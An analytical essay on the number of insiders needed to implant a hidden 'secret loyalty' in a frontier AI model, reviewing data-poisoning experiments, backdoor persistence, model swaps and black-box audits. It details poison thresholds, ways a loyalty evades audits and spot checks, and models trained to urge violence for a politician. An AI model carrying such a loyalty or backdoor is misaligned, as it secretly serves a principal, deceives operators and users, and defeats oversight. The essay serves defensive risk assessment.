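# How few insiders are needed to implant a secret loyalty in a frontier AI model

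## What a secret loyalty is and who counts as an insider

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone deliberately trains into an AI model so that the model serves a particular person, company or state, usually called the principal. Secret loyalties matter most in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A handful of companies build these models, and governments, banks, armies and software firms use the same few models in thousands of places, so one altered model could act for its principal in all of them.

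Such a plan is harder to keep secret the more people inside the developer have to be in on it. If it takes fifty knowing participants, the organiser has to find fifty people who will not refuse, boast, quarrel or go to a lawyer, which means sounding out more than fifty. If it takes only two, they might never discuss it outside a private conversation.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an unlawful order. A similar limit applies inside an AI company. In April 2025 Forethought judged that planting a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult because the training took so much technical work, but it expected this to change as AI systems replaced the staff. Developers can also act on the number of insiders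 needed. A security team can't inspect employees' motives, but it can find out whether one person alone can change a model, and rewrite the rules if so.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, states explicitly that someone must also have caused the loyalty on purpose.

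The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at the developer or some other powerful actor. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training infrastructure is included. These are rough guesses, but they show that the principal and the people who implant the loyalty can be different. For example, a foreign intelligence service may recruit an engineer who gains nothing from the loyalty except money.

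Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behavior, from one trigger the attacker chose to a continuous assessment of every situation. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses its response, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it judges would help the party it is loyal to.

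A coding model with a loyalty that is narrow in both respects might insert one particular flaw when it sees one particular company's name, and otherwise write ordinary code. If the loyalty is broad in both, a model doing office work across a ministry might consider in every task whether something there could help a certain executive. It would usually do nothing, but when it did act it would choose its own means, perhaps delaying a rival's contract or softening a critical report.

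Researchers have built examples near the narrow end. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that favour one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave normally. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty, and detection stayed low, though it improved, when they knew which politician was favoured. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. The audit results are good evidence that a narrow loyalty can go undetected under questioning, but much weaker evidence about the broad kind, which Banerjee fears more.

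A loyalty can also be narrow in when it activates but broad in what it does. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, distinguishes a loyalty that is always on from one that activates only when given a password and then pursues its hidden goal with full strategic awareness. The difference affects how many people a plan needs. An always-on loyalty may need nobody after training, but a password-activated one needs someone to get the password to the deployed model. In Davidson's scenario, that person is an insider.

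Some biases towards a particular party are public. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a published chain of command for settling conflicts between the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduces a public document that directly shapes the behaviour of the company's model, Claude. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that this document ranks Anthropic above both the businesses that deploy Claude and the end users. People can read such a ranking and object to it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like these, while secret loyalties are designed to evade such checks.

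An undisclosed bias can also be accidental. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, the individual was Elon Musk, and Musk's company xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was an accidental misalignment, meaning that training produced a disposition nobody set out to create, and no conspirators were involved. But an accidental loyalty and a planted one might look much alike from outside, so someone who had planted one could plausibly claim it was an accident.

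A simple backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and it need not serve anyone. Kwon, in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, finds the main difference to be that the maker of a backdoor fixes both trigger and behaviour during training, while the maker of a loyalty sets a goal and leaves the model to work out what would advance it. In one experiment that Kwon cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor. Outsiders can also create them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which gave users a way around its safety guardrails. Pliny acted alone, did not work for the company, and created the backdoor without a principal behind it.

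Writers disagree about which backdoors count as secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on threats and countermeasures, excludes models that only drop their safeguards for anyone who types a password. Kwon and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes a backdoor serving a particular principal. The wider definition is better for estimating how many insiders are needed, since an assessor who looks only for the most sophisticated kind may miss a plan that is easier to carry out and needs fewer participants.

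### How a frontier model comes into being

Anyone who wants to implant a secret loyalty has to do it at some stage of a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order of these stages, though in practice they overlap.

In pre-training, the first stage, staff collect, clean and filter a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. The model learns from it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Because much of the material is public, an outsider can try data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned examples survive filtering or have the intended effect.

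Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour, although artificially generated data is reducing that. Most of the data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tampering at this stage generally requires inside access. They allow for exceptions, such as when a company trains on feedback from ordinary users.

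During post-training, developers typically train and test the model repeatedly until it meets their specifications. Ordinary tests measure what the model can do and how it behaves. An alignment audit searches systematically for hidden goals by examining the model's behaviour or its internal workings.

To release the model, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, and makes the whole system available. Release may be internal at first. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies were already using models themselves months before the public could. The copy that goes into service may not be the copy that passed the tests. Replacing an approved copy with another is called a model swap, and it can put a loyalty into service without changing the approved model's training data.

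Developers keep updating a model for as long as it is in use, often by fine-tuning it further, which complicates a plotter's timing. Banerjee argues that a loyalty is most likely to last if it is implanted at the end of training, because no later training can weaken it, but that frontier models are never really finished. A plan may therefore need a conspirator who stays in the job and can implant the loyalty again, or a loyalty that resists later training.

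### The people around a plan

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. For an AI model, the insiders who matter are those with authorised access to its data, code, approvals or weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). This group includes executives as well as engineers, and outside firms that supply training data.

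Official guidance mostly sorts insider threats by intent. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's revised guide, which has new material on AI and remote work, covers malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional acts. Asking what each person knows is more useful for finding out how many people it takes to implant a secret loyalty.

Conspirators are insiders who take part knowing the purpose. They may be foreign recruits, ideologues, people with a grievance or the company's own leaders, and not all of them need to do technical work. An executive who orders the change and an engineer who makes it are two conspirators if both know what it is for. A principal in a foreign ministry who has no access to the developer is not an insider and does not add to the count.

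Unwitting helpers are people whose work or approval the plan needs but who do not know its purpose. One might start a training run and another might approve a data set, each believing it to be routine. A less clear case is an engineer who takes money to approve a change after being told that it will only spare a colleague embarrassment. This engineer knows that something is wrong but not what the change is for, so they still count as an unwitting helper, but they have more to hide than an honest colleague and less reason to speak up.

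Some apparent insiders are people whose accounts an intruder has stolen. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined attack in 2028 in which Chinese operatives trick their way into the accounts of several pre-training engineers and go on to compromise a widely used coding model. Several employees' names would appear in the access logs, even though none of them had joined the plot. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult" to separate malice from a mistake or a compromised account. An investigator therefore cannot infer the number of conspirators from the number of accounts, because one intruder may have used five accounts and a guilty employee may claim to have been hacked.

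Bystanders have no part in the plan but might notice it. They include a colleague puzzled by an unexplained training run, an auditor, or a customer who spots an odd pattern in the model's answers. They don't count as conspirators, but they can end the plan. *Secretly Loyal AIs* suggests that an attacker may wait while AI does only part of the research, because too many potential whistleblowers would still be involved. People also move between groups. If an unwitting helper becomes suspicious, the conspirators have to fool them again, recruit them, or leave them free to report, and recruiting them makes the conspiracy larger.

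### Headcount

The headcount of a plan is the smallest number of conspirators with which it could work under given controls. Real plotters may recruit more people than they need. The headcount can be zero, as in the stolen-accounts scenario.

The number of insiders needed to implant a secret loyalty in a frontier model depends on at least four things: the kind of loyalty *L*, the stage attacked *S*, the controls in force *C*, and the risk of discovery *R* that the plotters will accept. This number can be written as *H*(*L*, *S*, *C*, *R*). For fixed *L*, *C* and *R*, the number for a whole company is the lowest value of *H* across all stages. Requiring three people to approve every change to the post-training data therefore adds little protection if one engineer can still swap the finished model.

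Security controls can change which attack is easiest as well as how many people it takes. At the weakest of the security levels Davidson compares, a company audits its trained models but cannot reliably stop someone from swapping in a different one. Davidson suspected that frontier developers were in this position. The easiest attack there is probably to prepare a separate model and swap it in, without poisoning any data. If the company blocks swaps, the attacker has to work through the training process instead. If it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, the attacker has to get poisoned data past that record or find someone able to interfere with it.

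Accepting more risk can reduce the number of insiders needed, because plotters can then attempt cruder plans that take fewer people. Wanting less risk can favor either more people or fewer. An extra conspirator on the audit team might keep a test from exposing the loyalty, but could also talk. If plotters are cautious enough, no number of people would make the risk acceptable. How much risk they accept depends on what they stand to lose. Banerjee and Aarne expect an employee to fear prosecution, and a state to fear diplomatic consequences and retaliation. A foreign service willing to sacrifice its recruit might therefore attempt a one-person plan that the recruit would never try on their own initiative.

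## How many poisoned documents a model needs

Until October 2025, most research measured a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. This gave some support to the idea that poisoning a frontier model would take millions of documents. If it did, a plan that relied on data poisoning might need a whole team just to produce them, and a larger team for each new generation of models.

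### The percentage assumption

A typical example is *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Yiming Zhang and colleagues taught models several kinds of harmful behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data. A year earlier, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of a typical open training dataset, so 0.1% looked like a realistic target.

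But developers give larger models more data. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's parameters are essentially its weights. By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. To poison 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

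The percentage assumption therefore implied that models became safer as they grew, without extra work by developers. Anyone can put a few hundred pages on the internet, but writing a thousandth of the internet unnoticed would be impossible.

Zhang's experiments could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters, because the team trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

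### 250 documents at every size

The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and trained the two smaller sizes in separate runs on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model size and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every setup with three random seeds (different random starting conditions), for a total of 72 models.

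The researchers planted a very simple backdoor. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning each model into an assistant. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output was visibly degraded.

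With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor did not take hold in any model. The largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but this did not protect it. In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary, the smallest model had the weakest result for 250 documents on Chinchilla-optimal data, even though those documents made up the largest share of its training data. This is the opposite of what the percentage view predicts. The charts also show that models mostly began to break down after training on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

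The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest dataset's 260 billion tokens, or about one token in 619,000. The table compares this share with the number of documents of the same length that would fill 0.1% of each dataset. Its last row extrapolates to a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, almost sixty times the largest one in the experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would work at that scale.

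| Model | Dataset, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents that would fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| *Extrapolation, untested* | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

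The other behaviour Souly and colleagues tested in pre-training was a switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family. When they varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also compared an early, a middle and a very late checkpoint, and the very late one was no harder to poison than the early one, despite having been trained on about four times as much clean text.

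The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they arrived in dense clumps. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates to the model's weights matters as well as the number of examples, but they left this for later work.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples the backdoor required barely changed as they varied the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, though it took more poisoned examples than Llama. When they taught it to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.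 Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" fits a formula to its GPT-3.5-turbo results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number required for 80% success by about a sixth, so "near-constant" is a fair description. The paper cautions that other formulas would fit similar data, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. For the Pythia pre-training results, the fitted formula did not depend on the size of the dataset.

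The number is also constant only while everything else stays the same. It depends, for example, on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights. In GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. So an assessor can't assume that a figure of 250, or of 50, applies to every developer.

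Later studies have found thresholds of a similar kind. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small and roughly constant number of poisoned examples can also compromise the classifiers that developers use to screen out harmful requests.

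### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

A fixed amount of poison generally does less harm to a model's overall quality when the model trains on more clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pre-training data without aiming at any particular behaviour, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that shifted with model size and training time. The damage shrinks towards zero as ε does, so someone who wanted to make a large model worse overall would have to control a meaningful share of its data.

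Poisoning that relies on a trigger is different, because almost no clean document contains the trigger. Another million pages about cooking or tax law give the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so they don't contradict the few poisoned pages that contain it.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a related result for a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes. It calculates how strong a trigger must be when the attacker has poisoned a fraction π of one class. If the neuron cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only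 about 3.2 times as strong.

Language models do adapt their features, so this helps to explain why an attack weakens so little as the poisoned share of the training data shrinks. But it doesn't imply that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, because even the adaptable neuron needs a somewhat stronger trigger as the share falls, and Souly and colleagues kept their trigger the same.

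Clean data can sometimes make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone and saw no trace of the intended behaviour. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the behaviour appeared in 72% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. They suggest that the contrast between the two sets leads the model to connect the behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task as a whole. In another experiment, the effect was strong with 600 poisoned examples and almost disappeared with 100, although the total amount of data was the same.

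The same poisoned examples can be harmless in one dataset and effective in another, which complicates the rule that only the count matters, though a minimum count still applies. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore be falsely reassured, and would do better to test it together with the rest of the model's training data.

### Harder behaviours have taken more

Models can easily learn to produce gibberish or German. When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it acknowledged that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails. Pre-training experiments in 2026 tried harder behaviours, but on smaller models, and the figure of 250 remains untested above 13 billion parameters.

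*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In 161 runs, a 4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to take an extra, unauthorised action when a trigger was present, with the numbers of poisoned and clean examples varied separately. Success was again predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met the paper's standard of 90% success, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

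That's roughly ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch languages. The models and training settings differed as well, so the harder behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

Chance also strongly affected the results near the threshold. In one case, four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Training loss, the usual measure of how well training is going, was almost identical in all four.

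Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions of a real attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, put each model through clean post-training, and then tested whether the finished agent would issue an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. The table gives results for the more effective of the two kinds of poison they tried. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

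| Poisoned documents | Runs | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5, across all three sizes | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 4, across all three sizes | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3, one at each size | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest model to largest |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | 3 for each size and type of trigger | averages from 2.1% to 92.7% |

Here 250 documents had no effect, which appears to contradict the earlier finding. Part of the difference is document length. Hu and colleagues' totals work out to about 200 tokens per document, so 2,500 of theirs contain slightly more text than 250 of the earlier ones. But the attack with 2,500 documents succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, so length cannot be the whole explanation. A command is harder to learn than gibberish, and this one also had to survive post-training, which the 72 models never went through.

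The experiments don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data determines success for this behaviour. Each of the smaller doses had only one run per setting, and results varied widely at the highest dose, which had three. With the more effective trigger, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate at that dose ranged from 24% to 84% of prompts. At 50,000 documents, the same size of model had the best result, and its poisoned share was between those of the other two models.

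Model size had a clearer effect. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and the more effective trigger, the average success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the computing power to check.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a behaviour with no trigger. The researchers planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned them on clean data, a form of post-training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

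In the largest model, poison amounting to 0.001% of the tokens made it favour the chosen company 11.2 percentage points more often before tuning but only 2.3 points more often after. That dose is about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. A hundred times as much poison increased the shift after tuning to only 2.6 points. If a secret loyalty behaves more like a general preference than like a response to a trigger phrase, 250 is a poor guide to how many documents it would take.

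### Fading under further training

A backdoor learned in pre-training may not last until release. Souly and colleagues used clean data to continue training their Pythia models, which had a backdoor that made them switch to German. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, at speeds that varied between runs. In Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples.

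The researchers also trained the models directly against the behaviour, using German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These results probably overstate the defence's effectiveness, because they knew exactly which behaviour to train against. A developer who is unaware of a backdoor has to rely on general safety training to remove it by chance.

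General training did not remove the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model with about 500,000 documents. The agent still issued the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Backdoors vary in how well they survive later training, so it is safest to treat the number of documents needed to implant one as a minimum, because one that has to last until release may need more.

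### What the numbers mean for headcount

One person can write 250 documents, and with a language model could produce 50,000, or even the half-million in the largest doses above, without a colleague's help. The number of conspirators therefore does not depend on the volume of data, even if a behaviour harder to implant than gibberish took a thousand times as many documents. The 8.9 million documents in the extrapolated row of the first table would still mainly require computing time rather than staff, although getting that many into a dataset unnoticed would be a separate problem.

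Access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents they can insert. Anthropic argued that their main difficulty had always been getting any text they controlled into the data. An employee who can add data without anyone's approval does not face this difficulty. One who cannot will need either a conspirator or an unwitting helper, depending on who can change the data at that stage.

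Hiding the poisoned documents can also require more people, and their share of the dataset still affects how easily they are found. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random examples from a fine-tuning set containing 90 poisoned ones, and recognise any poisoned example they read. If the set holds 10,000 examples, they will almost certainly find one. If it holds 100,000, their chance is about 60%. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, reviewers who read 10,000 random documents of similar length would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of finding one. Larger datasets may therefore make it easier for a lone plotter to evade spot checks, although they would not help against software that reliably examined every document.

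Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on that study's tests after pre-training, against 58.3% for the clean version. Using too much poisoned data can still expose the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, most of the successfully backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger.

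The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the model, the behaviour, the learning rate and any later training, so skill matters. Someone who knows the developer's training settings and can examine the finished model can judge whether a plan will work or has worked. Anyone else has to guess, and may get only one attempt for each new model. A senior engineer might have both the skill and the access, so one insider could be enough. A contractor who supplies data might have neither the settings nor the finished model, and would then have to recruit someone who did or accept a high chance of failure.

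## Why a loyalty is harder to plant than a trigger phrase

To print gibberish on seeing a certain phrase, a model only has to learn a single association. Serving someone's interests is more complex because the model has to recognize chances to help that person, estimate whether anyone would catch it, and choose a useful action. Souly and colleagues tested only simple associations, so their figure of 250 documents may be far too low for a loyalty.

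Nobody has measured how much data planting a broad loyalty would take. The closest experiment is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger planted a narrow loyalty and then tried to detect it.

### A narrow loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted the loyalty to appear only when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. The model would then encourage the user to go ahead, even with violence or sabotage. It was supposed to act as a normal assistant with everyone else, including the politician's moderate supporters and extremists who backed someone else.

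No fixed phrase identifies such a user, so the model has to understand the conversation. But the researchers chose the response in advance, so their models never had to work out what would help the politician. A broadly loyal model would do that all the time.

All three model sizes learned the loyalty about equally well. It appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

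For comparison, the researchers used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model to output a declaration of love for the politician in response to a fixed phrase. This simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000, roughly 67 times as many, to reach 70%.

Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the fine-tuning set. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant test conversations, respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

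In all three runs the model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, and only the amount of ordinary data changed, so these percentages aren't evidence that a loyalty needs a fixed share of the data. The similar results fit the idea that the count matters more than the share. But because the count never varied, the experiment can't show how many examples a loyalty needs, or whether that number would stay the same in a much larger dataset. Even the smallest share tested, 3.125%, is almost 20,000 times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues.

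### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, without looking at their internal workings. They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of what looks like its private notes
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

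They also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores the results. They repeated everything at five levels of knowledge, with 30 answers per model for each fixed technique and 20 Petri audits per model at each level. The table gives results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Five fixed techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
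| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% detection | No clear difference from untrained models |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3. As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician's identity | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | No clear difference |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others (7-billion model only) | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but also in many audits of untrained models |

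The best result at level 4 came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers. An auditor can ask again, so a low success rate could be enough if each answer were independent. With a 10% chance of success per question, 30 questions would then produce at least one confession about 96% of the time.

But models under this sort of pressure often invent hidden objectives. An AI judge picked out the answers that seemed to reveal the loyalty, and when the researchers checked these by hand, a third were false alarms. They could tell because they knew what they had planted. A real auditor wouldn't know that, and so couldn't check the confessions the same way.

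The models with diluted poison were even harder to catch. No fixed technique at level 4 exposed them more than about 3% of the time, and Petri triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 300 audits, all with full knowledge. The loyalty often failed to appear even when the conditions seemed right, probably because Petri's conversations differed from the training examples. A loyalty that rarely activates is hard to find but also of little use to the principal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable.

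In January 2026 Davidson thought that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but Kwon and colleagues state that people can already train open models to have loyalties that evade them. Both may be right about different loyalties. An auditor has many more chances to notice a hidden goal if the model pursues it in every conversation than if it waits for a rare type of user.

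Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset by how concerning they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned when poison made up 12.5% of the data, 3 of 5 at 6.25%, and 1 of 3 at 3.125%.

These samples are tiny, so they allow only a rough calculation. Each batch produced two false alarms, and the monitor gave its highest rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations. If those rates held when only one conversation in 1,000 was poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 50 top-rated conversations to find each poisoned one, which could still be done in an afternoon. At one in a million, the reviewer would have to read about 50,000.

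In their first write-up, Lamerton and Roger argue that a single example of a model giving practical advice on political violence should trigger a full investigation, because post-training data has no innocent reason to contain one. They also warn that a monitor might find nothing to recognise in subtler poisoned data. Their own data was blatant, but data for a loyalty that only softens criticism of an executive might not be.

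Auditors inside a developer can also examine a model's internal workings, which this study did not try. In its research agenda, Forethought suggests checking whether the model treats one person or organisation as specially important when it decides what to do. It cautions that this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person or organisation, and that a narrow loyalty may leave less to find than a broad one. Earlier studies easily found planted behaviours with such methods, but *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, examines whether the usual way of building test models makes those behaviours unrealistically easy to find.

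### The loyalty may spread

Training a model to do one thing can change how it does many other things. Banerjee gives the example of emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models then generated statements in favor of violence and of AIs enslaving humans.

An attacker could run into the same problem. Suppose they want Claude to lean gently towards North Korea's view of sanctions and nuclear policy, and otherwise behave normally. In Banerjee's scenario, the model might learn to support authoritarian governments in general. Users would soon notice, and the principal would have gained nothing.

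Banerjee nevertheless doubts that this will stop anyone, because planted loyalties have so far worked as intended in two studies, Phantom Transfer and one by Lamerton and Roger. Lamerton and Roger's study supports the claim, but it also shows that a loyalty can appear where it wasn't intended. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a simpler dataset, the loyalty appeared in 22% of conversations with users who weren't extreme and in 19% of those about other politicians. Most of those politicians resembled the intended one, so the model had apparently become loyal to a type of politician. More careful training data nearly eliminated the problem, at least for this narrow behaviour.

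Crudely implanted backdoors have other side effects. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to benchmark detection methods. Scores barely changed on three general tests, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the changes ranged from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10. It also became easier to get many of the models to break their safety rules, using prompts unrelated to the planted trigger.

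The triggers were hard to recover. The team's best method found them 42% of the time and two others never did, even though the investigators knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find the trigger but easy to see that something about the model is "weird", and they doubt that anyone would deploy such models. This makes a plot harder to carry out, because a developer can reject a model for being odd without learning that it was loyal to someone.

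### Later training may erase it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was for a while the standard reference on this question. It gave models backdoors and then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

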